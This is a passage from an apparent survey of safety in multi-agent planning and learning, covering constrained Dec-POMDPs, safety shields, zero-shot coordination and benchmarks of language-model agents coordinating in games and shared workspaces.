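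The alternative is to state the limit itself. Wu, Jennings and Chen, in *Sample-Based Policy Iteration for Constrained DEC-POMDPs*, introduced a model for this in 2012. A constrained Dec-POMDP adds one or more costs Ck(s, a), each with a limit ck. The task is to maximise the expected total reward subject to

E[C1 + C2 + … over all steps] ≤ limit, separately for each type of cost

If the cost is 1 when the agents first enter a bad state and 0 otherwise, the expected total cost is V and the limit is δ.

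Wu and colleagues used energy as the cost and compared three approaches on standard test problems. One ignored energy, one subtracted it from the reward, and their own method treated the energy budget as a constraint. The table shows how often the agents exceeded the budget in runs of 20 steps:

| Test problem | Energy ignored | Energy subtracted from reward | Energy constrained |
|---|---|---|---|
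| Box pushing | 100% | 83.5% | 1.65% |
| Mars | 98.5% | 92.1% | 0.5% |
| Meeting on a 3 × 3 grid | 64.6% | 0% | 9.9% |
| DecTiger | 100% | 97.8% | 0% |

In box pushing, none of the weights tried for energy in the reward did as well as the constraint. In the meeting problem, subtracting energy from the reward kept the robots within budget, but largely because they tended to stand still, which used no energy. They earned 0.36 over 20 steps, compared with 8.87 for the constrained method.

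The constrained method still exceeded the budget in some runs, partly because it estimates costs from samples and partly because the constraint applies to the average. A budget of 10 units allows a policy that uses 5 units in half of all runs and 15 in the other half. If running out of energy is dangerous, the designer should instead treat an empty battery as a bad state and limit the probability of reaching it. The model's state must then include the battery level, which makes the Markov chain larger.

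*Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs* (2023) proves strong duality for teams with discounted costs over an unlimited period, which means that the best value under the limits equals the value obtained by choosing the right penalties. A learning algorithm can therefore adjust the penalties as it goes. But even the right penalty may not single out one safe policy. At a penalty of about 683, the plans with three and four clues are equally good, although one has a risk of 16% and the other 2%.

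A shared coin can then be useful even to agents with plenty of memory. If the limit on V is 10% and the team can choose only among the four plans, the best plan that meets the limit uses four clues and earns 27.6. If the agents instead toss a biased coin before they start, and use three clues with probability 59% and four otherwise, V is 10% and the expected reward rises to about 82. The earlier argument against coins does not apply because the three-clue plan, which has the higher reward, breaks the limit when used alone. A designer who accepts the coin toss also accepts a 16% risk whenever the coin selects three clues.

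An exact check can catch controllers that exceed the limit, however the designer finds them. Chakraborty and colleagues build this check into the search for a single agent's controller. A planner that samples possible futures suggests actions, and a learning algorithm turns the suggestions into a finite-state controller. A model checker then examines every state of the resulting Markov chain and calculates the exact probability of staying safe. If the probability is too low, the checker returns sequences of events that lead to a bad state, and the learning algorithm uses them to correct the controller. The search may never finish, but any controller that passes is proven to meet the limit. For a team, the same check would have to cover every combination of the agents' nodes.

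## Filters that block unsafe actions, from 2018

A model checker certifies one finished joint policy, and the proof no longer applies once any agent's policy changes. In reinforcement learning, agents learn by trial and error, so their policies keep changing, and an agent may enter a bad state long before it has learned to avoid it. A shield is a filter that restricts an agent to actions proved safe. The proof holds whatever policy chooses among those actions, so a shield can protect agents during learning as well as afterwards.

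Alshiekh and colleagues first applied shields to reinforcement learning in 2018, for a single agent. *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2022) describes two ways a shield can work. It can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can replace any unsafe action the agent proposes with a safe one, in which case the learning algorithm also records a penalty for the unsafe proposal so that the agent gradually stops making it.

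To build a shield, the designer first writes a simplified model of the world, which records what can happen but not how likely it is. An algorithm then works backwards from the bad states:

1. Mark every bad state as unsafe.
2. In every other state, block each action that could lead to an unsafe state.
3. If a state has no allowed action left, mark it as unsafe too.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

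For example, suppose a car drives towards a cliff at up to three cells per step and can change its speed by at most 1 at each step. If it is on the last cell at speed 2, it must move at least one more cell, so the first round marks this state as unsafe. If it has two cells left at speed 3, it can slow down only to speed 2, which takes it to the last cell at that speed, so the second round marks this state too. A filter that checked only one step ahead would let the car enter this second state, and the car would then go over the edge.

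In 2021 ElSayed-Aly and colleagues extended shields to several agents. The single-agent algorithm works unchanged if it treats the whole group as one agent whose actions are joint actions, but this central shield must receive every agent's proposed action before it can approve any of them. To keep the problem small, ElSayed-Aly and colleagues also divided the environment into areas with separate shields. Melcer (2025) notes in *Safe Multi-Agent Learning via Shielding in Decentralized Environments* that agents must still communicate within an area and when they move between areas.

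### Local filters for agents that see the same facts

Without communication, each agent needs its own shield, and every combination of actions that these shields allow must be safe. Suppose two robots stand on either side of an empty cell, and each can enter it or wait. Of the four joint actions, only both entering is unsafe. A central shield can allow the other three, but separate shields cannot, because if each lets its robot enter, both robots may do so.

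The allowed joint actions must therefore form a product, meaning that each agent has its own set of allowed actions and every combination of them is safe. This example has two largest products. In one, robot 1 may enter or wait while robot 2 must wait, and in the other the roles are reversed.

In 2022 Melcer, Amato and Tripakis published an algorithm that turns a central shield into local ones. For each situation it picks one safe joint action, then tries to add more actions for each agent in turn. It keeps an addition only if every new combination is safe. If the algorithm starts from "both wait" and considers robot 1 first, robot 1 may take either action and robot 2 has to wait, so robot 1 has the right of way. Melcer compares this to a stop sign, where all the drivers can see who is at the crossing and have already agreed on who goes first.

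Each agent must also be able to keep its shield up to date without seeing what the others did. Suppose each agent controls a valve, and water flows through an open valve only some of the time. An agent that sees no water cannot tell whether another agent's valve is closed or open but dry. If the shield's next state would depend on which is true, the algorithm rejects the addition.

Local shields can be almost as permissive as central ones. In tests with two agents on grid maps, the central shield allowed an average of 23.30 of the 25 joint actions, and the local shields allowed 22.07. Agents with either type of shield had no collisions, while unshielded agents averaged up to 12.3 per 100 test runs. In another test, two particles with momentum observed only their relative position. Without shields, they broke the safety rules about 116 times per 100 runs from random starting positions. Shields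 prevented every violation because they could calculate the velocity from successive positions.

The method requires both agents to have the same information, as they did in these tests, so it does not cover two robots that each rely on their own camera.

### Choosing all the filters at once

When agents see different things, working out what the others believe again requires endless reasoning about beliefs about beliefs. Melcer points out that an agent even has to consider what it would believe in states it has already ruled out, because the others may not have ruled them out.

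Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2024), in *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments*, avoid this reasoning by choosing the allowed actions for every agent and every observation together, before the agents start:

1. Compute a central shield, which gives the safe joint actions in each state.
2. For each state, list the largest products of individual action sets that contain only safe joint actions.
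3. Choose one product for each state.
4. For each observation an agent can receive, find all the states in which it could receive that observation. Allow only the actions that the chosen products permit in all of them.
5. Check that at least one action remains for every observation.

The difficulty lies in step 3. Their example has two agents that each choose action 0 or 1. In one state they must choose the same action, and in the other they must choose different actions. Agent 1 can see which state they are in, but agent 2 cannot. Each state has two possible products, so there are four ways to choose:

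| Actions in the "same" state (agent 1, agent 2) | Actions in the "different" state (agent 1, agent 2) | What agent 2 may do in both |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 1 | nothing |
| 0, 0 | 1, 0 | choose 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 1 | choose 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 0 | nothing |

The second and third rows work because agent 2 always takes the same action and agent 1 adapts. The other two rows require agent 2 to act differently in two states it cannot tell apart. An algorithm that picks a product for each state without considering the other states may therefore leave no allowed action, even though a solution exists.

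Trying every combination is impossible in larger problems, since 100 states with two products each already give about 10^30. Melcer and colleagues instead use a SAT solver, a program that looks for values of true-or-false variables that make a formula true. One group of variables represents which product the solver chooses for each state, and another represents which actions each agent may take after each observation. The formula requires that:

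- the solver chooses one product for every state;
- if the chosen product excludes an action for an agent, that agent's filter blocks the action after every observation possible in that state;
- every observation leaves at least one allowed action.

In the two-valve plant, each of the four alarm combinations has two safe settings. A solver would find no solution, because picking one allowed setting for each alarm reading would give two fixed policies that never fail, and no such policies exist. A shield therefore cannot overcome the 25% limit.

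In other cases, a failed search does not prove that no shield exists. The general problem is undecidable, so an algorithm that always finishes must sometimes miss a solution. This method requires a safe choice in every state that the central shield permits, whereas stricter filters might keep the agents out of the difficult states. The filters may also need earlier observations, which a designer can include by treating the last few observations as one longer observation and running the solver again.

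### The Flashlight test

The value of history is clearest in a test called Flashlight. Two agents on a 6 × 6 grid must reach their goals without colliding. They must move at every step, so they cannot stay safe by standing still. Normally each sees only the squares next to it. When either agent turns on its flashlight, they can see each other up to five squares away for one step. The flashlight then takes several steps to recharge.

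The table gives the average reward from random starting positions. The team earns 100 points when both agents reach their goals and receives small penalties along the way. Later rewards count for less.

| Type of shield | Reward, recharge time 3 | Reward, recharge time 6 | Violations per 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local, no history | 65.4 | −23.8 | 0 |
| Local, one step of history | 74.9 | 30.0 | 0 |
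| Local, two steps of history | 74.4 | 62.9 | 0 |
| Central | 84.7 | 76.9 | 0 |
| None | 83.4 | 83.5 | 7.2 (time 3), 5.5 (time 6) |

An agent that cannot see the other agent and keeps no history may make only moves that are safe wherever the other agent might be. History lets it narrow down those positions, because the other agent cannot have moved far since it was last seen. History matters more when the recharge time is longer, because the agent then spends more steps unable to see the other.

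History makes the search larger. The solver needed less than 0.1 seconds without history, 3 seconds with one step, and 273 seconds with two steps, which required a formula with about 26 million variables. One step kept agents safe but was not always enough for them to do the task well. On a 10 × 10 grid with a recharge time of 4, agents with one step of history earned −55.1, compared with 38.9 under a central shield.

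At a recharge time of 6, the unshielded agents earned the most, although they broke the safety rules 5.5 times per 100 runs. Each violation carried a 30-point penalty, so violations lowered the average reward by at most 1.65 points per run. These figures exclude the learning period, when unshielded agents committed hundreds of thousands of violations and shielded agents committed none.

### Filters with a longer memory

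Remembering a fixed number of past observations does not help an agent whose observations never change. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Yang and Yoshida, 2026) illustrates this with "blind agents", two robots that must reach their targets on a small grid without seeing anything useful. A filter based only on observations would have to allow the same actions at every step, and no such filter is safe here.

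The solution is a kind of timetable, in which the designer specifies safe positions for both robots after each of three steps, ending with both at their targets. A compiler turns the timetable into a small machine for each robot, which resembles a finite-state controller but outputs a set of allowed actions instead of a single action. The robots remain blind, but the machines keep track of the step and allow the right move at each one. A model checker confirmed that the robots could never collide or run out of allowed actions. The guarantee holds only if the robots share a clock, because a robot that starts one step late will be in the wrong place at every later step.

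If the robots can see something, each machine keeps a list of the situations that fit its robot's observations so far and allows only actions that are acceptable in all of them. Sometimes no such action exists, which Yang and Yoshida call shield failure.

They compared two shields on path-finding problems. The cautious shield uses one rule for all situations, which often forces robots to stay where they are. The detailed shield has a separate rule for each combination of observations and so permits more movement. In the table, the robots chose at random among their allowed actions on a 4 × 4 grid with nine obstacles:

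| Robots | View | Shield | Collision | Shield failure | All robots arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | – | none | 72.7% | – | 27.3% |
| 2 | 1 cell | cautious | 0% | 0% | 5.5% |
| 2 | 1 cell | detailed | 0% | 0% | 90.6% |
| 2 | none | detailed | 0% | 32.5% | 29.5% |
| 3 | – | none | 96.9% | – | 3.1% |
| 3 | 1 cell | cautious | 0% | 0% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 1 cell | detailed | 0% | 41.4% | 25.6% |
| 3 | 2 cells | detailed | 0% | 2.2% | 53.3% |

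Both shields eliminated collisions, but neither worked well for three robots with a narrow view. Under the cautious shield, the robots almost never reached their destinations, and under the detailed one, they ran out of allowed actions in 41.4% of runs. Letting them see one cell farther reduced this to 2.2%. For two robots that could see one cell, the detailed shield was safe and useful.

A collision rate of 0% is less reassuring when the shield often fails, leaving a robot with no allowed action. A real robot must still do something, even if it only stands still, and the shield does not guarantee that this is safe. The 2024 method by Melcer and colleagues avoids such failures during operation because the solver accepts only filters that always leave an allowed action. With Yang and Yoshida's method, the designer should use the model checker to calculate the worst-case chance of shield failure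 before running the robots.

### Relying on other agents' promises

All the methods based on a central shield become slow as the number of agents grows, because the number of joint states grows exponentially. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, instead compute each local shield separately, using only what its agent can observe.

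One example is a line of ten cars. The environment drives the front car, and the other nine each have an agent that sees its own speed, the speed of the car in front and the distance between them. Every gap must stay above 0 and below 200 metres. This seems impossible to guarantee locally at first, because a car cannot stop the car behind from hitting it, and a collision would leave it standing still, unable to control its distance from the car in front.

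Assume-guarantee reasoning solves this problem by having each component guarantee something on the assumption that others keep their own guarantees. The rearmost car has no car behind it, so its shield can guarantee a safe gap without assuming anything about another car. The next car's shield can then assume that the rearmost car will not hit it, and so on up the line.

For three cars and gaps of up to 50 metres, a central shield took 78 minutes to compute, while the local shields took 3 seconds. With gaps of up to 200 metres, the central computation was less than 3% complete after 12 hours, while the local method took 6.5 seconds. The same local shield worked for all nine cars because they all face the same problem.

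Brorholt and colleagues also trained cars without a shield, using a standard learning algorithm and a penalty for unsafe states. The task was to keep the gaps between cars small, and the best unshielded policy kept them smaller than the shielded cars did. The researchers found that its cars drove very close together despite the risk of a crash.

To avoid circular reasoning, the promises must follow a fixed order in which no agent relies on a promise that depends on its own. Suppose two robots must both stay out of an aisle, and each promises to stay out as long as the other does. If both enter at the same moment, neither breaks its promise, because the other did not stay out. The promises therefore do not guarantee safety. The designer also has to find suitable promises by hand, which Brorholt and colleagues describe as an art.

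### Checking circular promises together

Some tasks need agents to rely on each other's promises. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) handles this by checking all the promises together as a unit, called a contract.

Their simplest example has the same structure as the case of the two robots beside an empty cell. Any joint action is safe unless both robots enter, and the team does best if robot 1 enters and robot 2 waits. If each filter allows only actions that are safe whatever the other robot does, both robots must wait. But if robot 2 is guaranteed always to wait, robot 1's filter can let it enter.

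In a larger example, Pressure Plate, two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a third, the runner, goes through to a goal. The safety rule is that the runner must always have a way back until it reaches the goal. With independent filters, the holders might step off their plates at any time, so the runner can never go through a door. The contract requires the holders to stay on their plates until the runner reaches the goal, so the runner can rely on the doors staying open.

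To check a contract, an algorithm first confirms that the promises together imply the safety rule. It adds a monitor for each promise to the model, which enters a bad state once that promise is broken beyond repair. The algorithm then starts with all combinations of world and monitor states and repeatedly removes those that fail either of two tests:

- No monitor is in a bad state.
- Every agent has a non-empty set of allowed actions, and every combination of these actions leads only to states that remain on the list.

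If the starting state is still on the list when nothing more changes, the contract is valid, and the sets of allowed actions become the agents' shields.

This avoids the circular reasoning of the aisle example because the proof moves forward in time. All the promises hold at the start, and if they hold at one step, they also hold at the next, whatever combination of allowed actions the agents take. Two robots that might both enter the aisle would fail the second test, because both entering leads to a state that is not on the list.

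Computers can also search for suitable promises. In their largest tests, Adalat and colleagues considered up to 12,001 possible contracts and found up to 390 valid ones. A learning algorithm then tried the valid contracts during training to see which gave the highest reward. Every valid contract is safe, so a poor choice only lowers the reward.

All agents must use the same contract during a run, and they may change it only between runs. In the simplest example, one valid contract lets robot 1 enter while robot 2 waits, and another lets robot 2 enter while robot 1 waits. If each robot follows the contract that lets it enter, they collide.

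In three of the six test environments, no independent filters could enforce the chosen safety rule, but contracts could. Each agent must still be able to work out its allowed actions from the contract and its own observations. Adalat and colleagues assume that it can, whereas the SAT-based method searches for filters that meet this requirement.

### What the model must include

These proofs concern the simplified model, and they apply to the real system only under conditions that Melcer and colleagues set out in their 2024 paper. Every real state must correspond to a state in the model, and every bad real state must correspond to a bad state in the model. The model must also include every change that can happen in the real system and every observation that an agent can receive there.

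The model may safely include events that never happen. The Flashlight model, for example, omits the charge level and allows any attempt to turn on a flashlight to fail. This makes the shield more restrictive than necessary, but still safe. If the model includes too many such events, the algorithm may find no shield. For example, a model that treats all distances of two squares or more as one state does not show whether two agents are about to meet.

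A missing event is much more dangerous because the algorithm can still produce a shield, and the proof will look correct. In the model of the line of cars, the front car never brakes harder than 2 m/s². If a real car can brake at 8 m/s², the shields may allow gaps that are too short. Mistakes are also easy to make in much simpler settings. Melcer and colleagues (2022) report writing several versions of their models for small grid problems, each with "subtle but serious bugs", before getting them right.

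### Learning the filter from experience

A learned shield needs no hand-built model. *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2025) trains a neural network for each agent to score every action's safety from 0 to 1. The agent may take any action that scores above 0.5. Dividing the scores by the highest one ensures that at least one action scores 1, so the agent always has an action it may take.

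The difficulty is that safety depends on the joint action. During training, the system therefore combines the individual scores Fi into a joint score:

F(s, a) = max( D(s, a), min over i of Fi(s, ai) )

Here D is another learned function. It can give a high score to joint actions that are safe even though one agent's filter blocks them, such as robot 2 entering the empty cell while robot 1, which has the right of way, waits. The joint score should be 1 for a safe joint action and close to 0 for an unsafe one. Since F is never lower than the smallest individual score, an F close to 0 means that at least one agent's action has a score close to 0, and that agent's filter blocks it.

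This argument is valid, but it assumes the network has learned the correct joint score for every state and action. Nobody has proved that for the trained networks. The agents also learn what is unsafe by doing it, so violations during training are unavoidable. The method works only when all agents see the full state and every state has a safe joint action. It therefore does not cover a car already going too fast to stop before the cliff.

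In tests on a grid and in a cooking game, violations fell to zero during training. In the cooking game, the shielded agents earned almost as much as unshielded ones, while agents that instead received a large penalty for collisions failed to learn the task. These results are weaker evidence than a proof. If 1,000 test runs produced no violations, the risk could still be as high as about 0.3% per run, at 95% confidence, and that limit would apply only under the test conditions. Melcer describes safety without a model as "best-effort".

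### A filter in every agent, from the same design

The shields in this section need no messages while the agents act, but every agent must have one. If a person drives a forklift among shielded robots, the safety proof covers the forklift only if the model includes everything the forklift might do. The designer may then find that no shield exists, or that the robots can hardly move.

As with the valves, the shields must all come from the same design. In the example with the "same" and "different" states, agent 2 always chooses 0 in one solution and 1 in the other. If agent 1 uses the first solution and agent 2 the second, they fail every time.

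In their 2024 experiments, Melcer and colleagues deliberately made some of the algorithm's choices random so that repeated runs would produce different shields. Two companies could therefore run the same program on the same model and still get shields that are unsafe together. To keep the guarantee, they would have to agree on one solution and give each agent its part of it.

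## Independently built agents without an agreed convention, from 2020

Developers who build agents for the same road or codebase often have no chance to agree on one set of shields or any other joint plan, so their agents first meet when they have to act together. Teams of agents usually learn by self-play, in which one algorithm controls all the agents and improves them together. This prepares them badly for unfamiliar partners. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) gives the example of robots that have to swerve to avoid each other. Some training runs produce a pair that swerves left, and others a pair that swerves right. Each pair passes safely, but robots from separate runs crash half the time. Researchers test for such clashes with cross-play, which pairs agents built or trained separately.

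### Agreeing on a method

Developers may be able to agree on a general training method but not on the policies it produces. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, named this problem zero-shot coordination because the agents get no practice together. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) points out that the developers must not agree on a random seed either, because the same code and seed would produce the same policies, which amounts to an agreed plan.

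In a game with ten levers, two strangers each pull one lever. If they pull the same one, they earn 1 point for any of the first nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth, and if they pull different levers, they earn nothing. Agents trained together by self-play settle on one of the first nine and earn 1. But agents from two separate training runs choose the same lever only one time in nine, so they average 0.11 when paired with each other (cross-play). A good method would choose the tenth lever, which earns slightly less but is the only one that both players can single out without having communicated.

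Other-play, the method that Hu and colleagues proposed, finds the tenth lever automatically. It uses the symmetries of the Dec-POMDP, which are ways to relabel its states, actions and observations that leave its probabilities and rewards unchanged. Swapping two of the first nine levers is a symmetry, but swapping one of them with the tenth is not. During training, each agent practises with a partner whose policy has gone through a random symmetry φ, so the method maximises

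the average of J(π1, φ(π2)) over all symmetries φ

where J is the expected reward. A policy that always pulls lever 1 then scores 1/9, and one that always pulls lever 10 scores 0.9.

Hu and colleagues also tested other-play on Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players can see each other's cards but not their own, and they rely on a limited number of hints. For each method, the researchers trained 12 agents and compared their scores with their own training partners and with each other:

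| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Standard, plus practice at judging which cards are playable | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-play, plus the same practice | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores are almost identical, so the failures in cross-play can't be predicted from them. In one case, an agent hinted at a colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took it to mean "play your second card". The best other-play agent also did better with people, but the team still lost all its lives in 45% of games, compared with 85% for an agent trained by standard self-play.

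Hu and colleagues argue that when both developers use the same method, no method does better than other-play. The argument assumes that the developers have the same model of the game and the same list of symmetries, and that they have no labels to coordinate by. *A New Formalism* describes the proof as informal. Developers may also implement the same method differently. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026), Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues varied the implementation details of other-play and kept the 11 versions that performed well in self-play. Agents from different versions scored an average of 4.85 together, compared with 4.89 for agents from separate runs of the same version. The test covered one game and one training algorithm, and all the agents used other-play.

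Other-play cannot help in the two-valve plant. Swapping "open" and "closed" for both valves leaves the safety rule unchanged, so this swap is a symmetry. If a pair of policies fails with probability V, the same pair with one controller's settings swapped fails with probability 1 − V. The average is therefore 50% for every pair, the same risk that a private coin guarantees against an arbitrary partner. But real valves do have labels, and if both developers independently thought it natural to keep a valve closed, the risk would again be 25%.

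### The cat, the dog and the light

Language-model agents read a description of their task in words, so they could use such labels to coordinate. Hayler and colleagues, at the University of Oxford, tested whether they do, using several small games. In Cat and Dog, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob, behind a wall, has to guess which. Alice moves first, and both players share the points:

| Player | Action | Points |
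|---|---|---|
| Alice | End the game | 1 |
| Alice | Remove the wall, so that Bob can see the animal | −5 |
| Alice | Turn on a light on Bob's side, or leave it off | 0 |
| Bob | Decline to guess | 0.5 |
| Bob | Guess correctly | 10 |
| Bob | Guess wrongly | −10 |

If both players know that "on" means "cat", they earn 10 every time. But "on" could just as well mean "dog", and they can't agree on a meaning beforehand. Removing the wall takes 5 points off their score and lets Bob earn 10, so it always yields 5. Suppose Alice thinks Bob will read the light as she intends with probability p, and that he will act on his reading. Signalling then earns 20p − 10 on average, which exceeds 5 only if p is above 75%. With two equally good codes and no other clue, p is 50%, so she should remove the wall.

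Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "on" for "cat", which worked well when it played with itself. In a game with GPT-5.2 as Bob, it wrote in its reasoning that neither code was better and that removing the wall would guarantee 5 points, but it still tried for 10. GPT-5.2 treated "dog" as the natural meaning of "on" and guessed wrong. Some other models, including Grok 4.1 Fast, turned the light on regardless of which animal they saw, so their signal carried no information. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, usually removed the wall.

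Coordination got worse when the researchers then told each model that its partner was an identical copy, although this should help a model that has a stable idea of the natural code. GPT-5.2 had removed the wall in about 75% of trials, but now did so in about 5% and otherwise turned the light on for both animals. Separate runs of the same model also disagreed when writing programs to play the game. Programs by Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 9.17 points when one program played both roles, and −7.5 when programs from separate runs played together.

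Results for newer models are mixed. The table shows how often each one removed the wall, depending on how much reasoning the researchers allowed:

| Model | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |

More reasoning helped all three models, especially Claude Opus 5. But GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than the older GPT-5.2. For the smaller GPT-5 mini, more reasoning lowered the average score from 3.23 to 0.86, because it more often assumed a convention that did not exist. Developers therefore cannot count on a more capable model being a safer partner.

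### A shared written principle

Hayler and colleagues found that a short instruction in every agent's prompt was a simple remedy for Cat and Dog. It told the agent to avoid any action that relies on an arbitrary convention, and to check for one by asking whether an equivalent signalling code could replace the one it had in mind, or whether two players could swap roles. The instruction is close to a plain-English version of other-play.

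They tested the text on all 16 pairings of four models from different companies, with five games each. Without the text, the pairings' average scores ranged from −1 to 7. With it, every pairing scored 5 in every game. Showing the models examples of good coordination from other games worked less well, and some pairings still averaged −1. The developers have to agree on the text, though not on what the light means, and their agents have to follow the text.

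The principle can make agents too cautious. In a ten-round version of the game, players can use the early rounds to establish a code. Without the text, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8 points in total and GPT-5.2 averaged 82.7. With the text, both took the safe option in every round and earned 50.

Another game, Brittle Bridge, shows why a safety test has to count harm separately from other failures. Two agents must cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it for more than one turn in a row. They lose 1,000 points for a collapse and 1 point for each turn. Hayler and colleagues count a game as failed if the agents score −20 or less, which happens after a collapse but also if they take too long. For two copies of Grok 4.1 Fast, the written principle raised the failure rate from 14% to 30% of 50 games, but it also raised the average score from −149.7 to −15.9. The first average is consistent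 with seven collapses. With the principle there were none, because a single collapse would have pulled the average below −20. The agents instead failed by getting stuck, each waiting for the other to go first, so the principle made the team safer if the bad state is a collapsed bridge.

### Copies that have to act differently

In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether copies of one model coordinate well because they reason alike, using 13 models and about 53,000 trials. Each copy had its own context, could not send messages and made a single choice. In the prompt, the researchers told it that the other players were running the same model and that it should maximise its own reward. They also rotated the action labels so that two copies could not appear to coordinate merely because both favoured the first option listed.

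They compared the results with a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. On their scale, 0 is the worst equilibrium that treats the players alike, 1 is the best joint outcome and −1 is the worst joint outcome. In two-player games, Gemini 3.5 Flash reached 1 in five of the seven game types, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in four. Most of the smaller open-weight models did well when the players had to choose the same action, but several scored below −0.5 when the players had to choose different actions.

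As with any identical programs, two copies that receive identical prompts and each independently choose A with probability q will choose differently with probability 2q(1 − q), which is at most 50%. In these tests, one copy was player 1 and the other was player 2, and the stronger models may have used this difference to do better.

Larger groups did worse. In games with four to six players in two teams and three actions each, nearly every model scored below the equilibrium in nearly every type of game. Sinishaw and colleagues left the two strongest models out of these games because of the cost, so those models' results for larger groups are unknown.

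### Five philosophers and five forks

Messages could provide the missing distinction, if the agents have enough time to exchange them. Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) tested this in *DPBench* with the dining philosophers problem, which Edsger Dijkstra formalised in 1965. Five philosophers sit round a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If all five pick up their left fork at once, each waits for a fork that a neighbour is holding, and nobody can eat.

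In the benchmark, a language model plays each philosopher. At every step it can grab one fork, release what it holds or wait. All five act at once and see only the forks next to them. A run counts as a deadlock if all five get stuck with one fork each, or if some have not eaten enough after 30 steps. Without messages, the results over 20 or 30 runs were:

| Agent | Runs that ended in deadlock | 95% confidence interval |
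|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 13.3% | 5.3–29.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 11.2–46.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 34.2–74.2% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 48.1–85.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 76.7% | 59.1–88.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 74.4–96.5% |

Random actions had the lowest rate because they break the symmetry, whereas five copies of one model tend to make the same move. The intervals in the table overlap too much to rank the models.

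Hasan and BusiReddyGari then changed one condition at a time for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model with the most deadlocks:

| Condition | Deadlock | Meals per step, whole group |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | 90% | 0.15 |
| One round of messages before each action | 86.7% | 0.14 |
| Three rounds | 0% | 0.56 |
| Five rounds | 5% | 0.53 |
| Told to think about what the others will do | 5% | 0.59 |
| Told to delay at random before grabbing | 0% | 0.28 |
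| Told that even-numbered philosophers take the right fork first and odd-numbered ones the left | 0% | 0.73 |
| Ten philosophers instead of five | 10% | 1.11 |

One round of messages made no significant difference. In a single round, all the agents announce their plans at once, so they may discover a clash but have to act before they can settle who will give way. With three rounds, they can revise their plans and see each other's revisions. The messages were still not firm promises, because agents did what they had announced only 76% of the time. If each agent independently follows its announced plan at that rate, all five do so only about 26% of the time.

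More agents and a longer task do not necessarily make messages more useful. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026), teams of agents playing in an open world earned only about 6% of the available reward in the easy, medium and hard settings alike. The hardest tasks required agents to gather materials, meet at one site and build at the same time. On these tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 7% of the reward, and no other language model earned more than 2%.

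### No deadlocks in 20 runs

The 0% results with three rounds of messages come from 20 runs each time. If a test finds no failures in n runs, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval that Hasan and BusiReddyGari use is

3.84 ÷ (n + 3.84)

For 20 runs without a failure, the upper limit is 16.1%, so the true deadlock rate could be about one in six. Lowering the limit to 1% would take about 380 runs without a failure, and lowering it to one in 100,000 would take about 384,000. The 80 games of Cat and Dog with the written principle, taken together, give an upper limit of 4.6%. These limits hold only for the tested models, prompts and tasks. For example, removing the goal from the philosophers' prompt raised Gemini's deadlock rate to 100%.

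The rule for odd and even philosophers, by contrast, has a proof as well as a test. When all five philosophers are stuck, each holds exactly one of the five forks, so either all hold their left fork or all hold their right. Under the rule, a philosopher with only one fork holds the one it takes first, which is the right fork for even numbers and the left for odd numbers. The five therefore cannot get stuck in this way if they all follow the rule. The 20 runs test whether Gemini 2.5 Flash follows it.

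The proof does not cover runs in which the philosophers wait too long. Claude Opus 4.5 failed in 60% of runs even when the philosophers took turns, which removes the symmetry. It spent about 36% of its actions waiting, compared with 11% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the runs reached the time limit. Neither kind of deadlock harms anyone in this game, but if the agents shared the controls of a chemical plant instead of forks, a designer would have to work out whether a standstill is safe.

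### Failures in working agent teams

Companies already run many language-model agents in parallel on shared files and data. *CoAgent* (2026) lists products that do this, including Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and Kimi Agent Swarm, which coordinates up to a hundred agents on one job. It also cites an audit of more than 200 records of multi-agent runs. More than a third of the failures came from misalignment between agents, for example when two agents worked on the same resource without knowing about each other. *Position: Multi-Agent Systems Should Prioritize Concurrency Control* (2026) cites overall failure rates of 41% to 86.7% on popular benchmarks. Most of these failures are unfinished or faulty work, so the figures are not violation probabilities.

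A common fault is the lost update, in which two agents read the same file, each prepares a change, and the second to save erases the first one's work. Users of open-source agent software report similar problems. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which the software failed to combine updates from parallel agents and lost some of their contributions.

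Database researchers solved this problem long ago for short transactions. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) explains that their solutions do not carry over directly because database theory assumes a short, limited time between reading data and saving a change, while a language model may think for seconds or minutes. Locking the file for that long holds up everyone else, and *CoAgent* notes that some agents run for hours or days.

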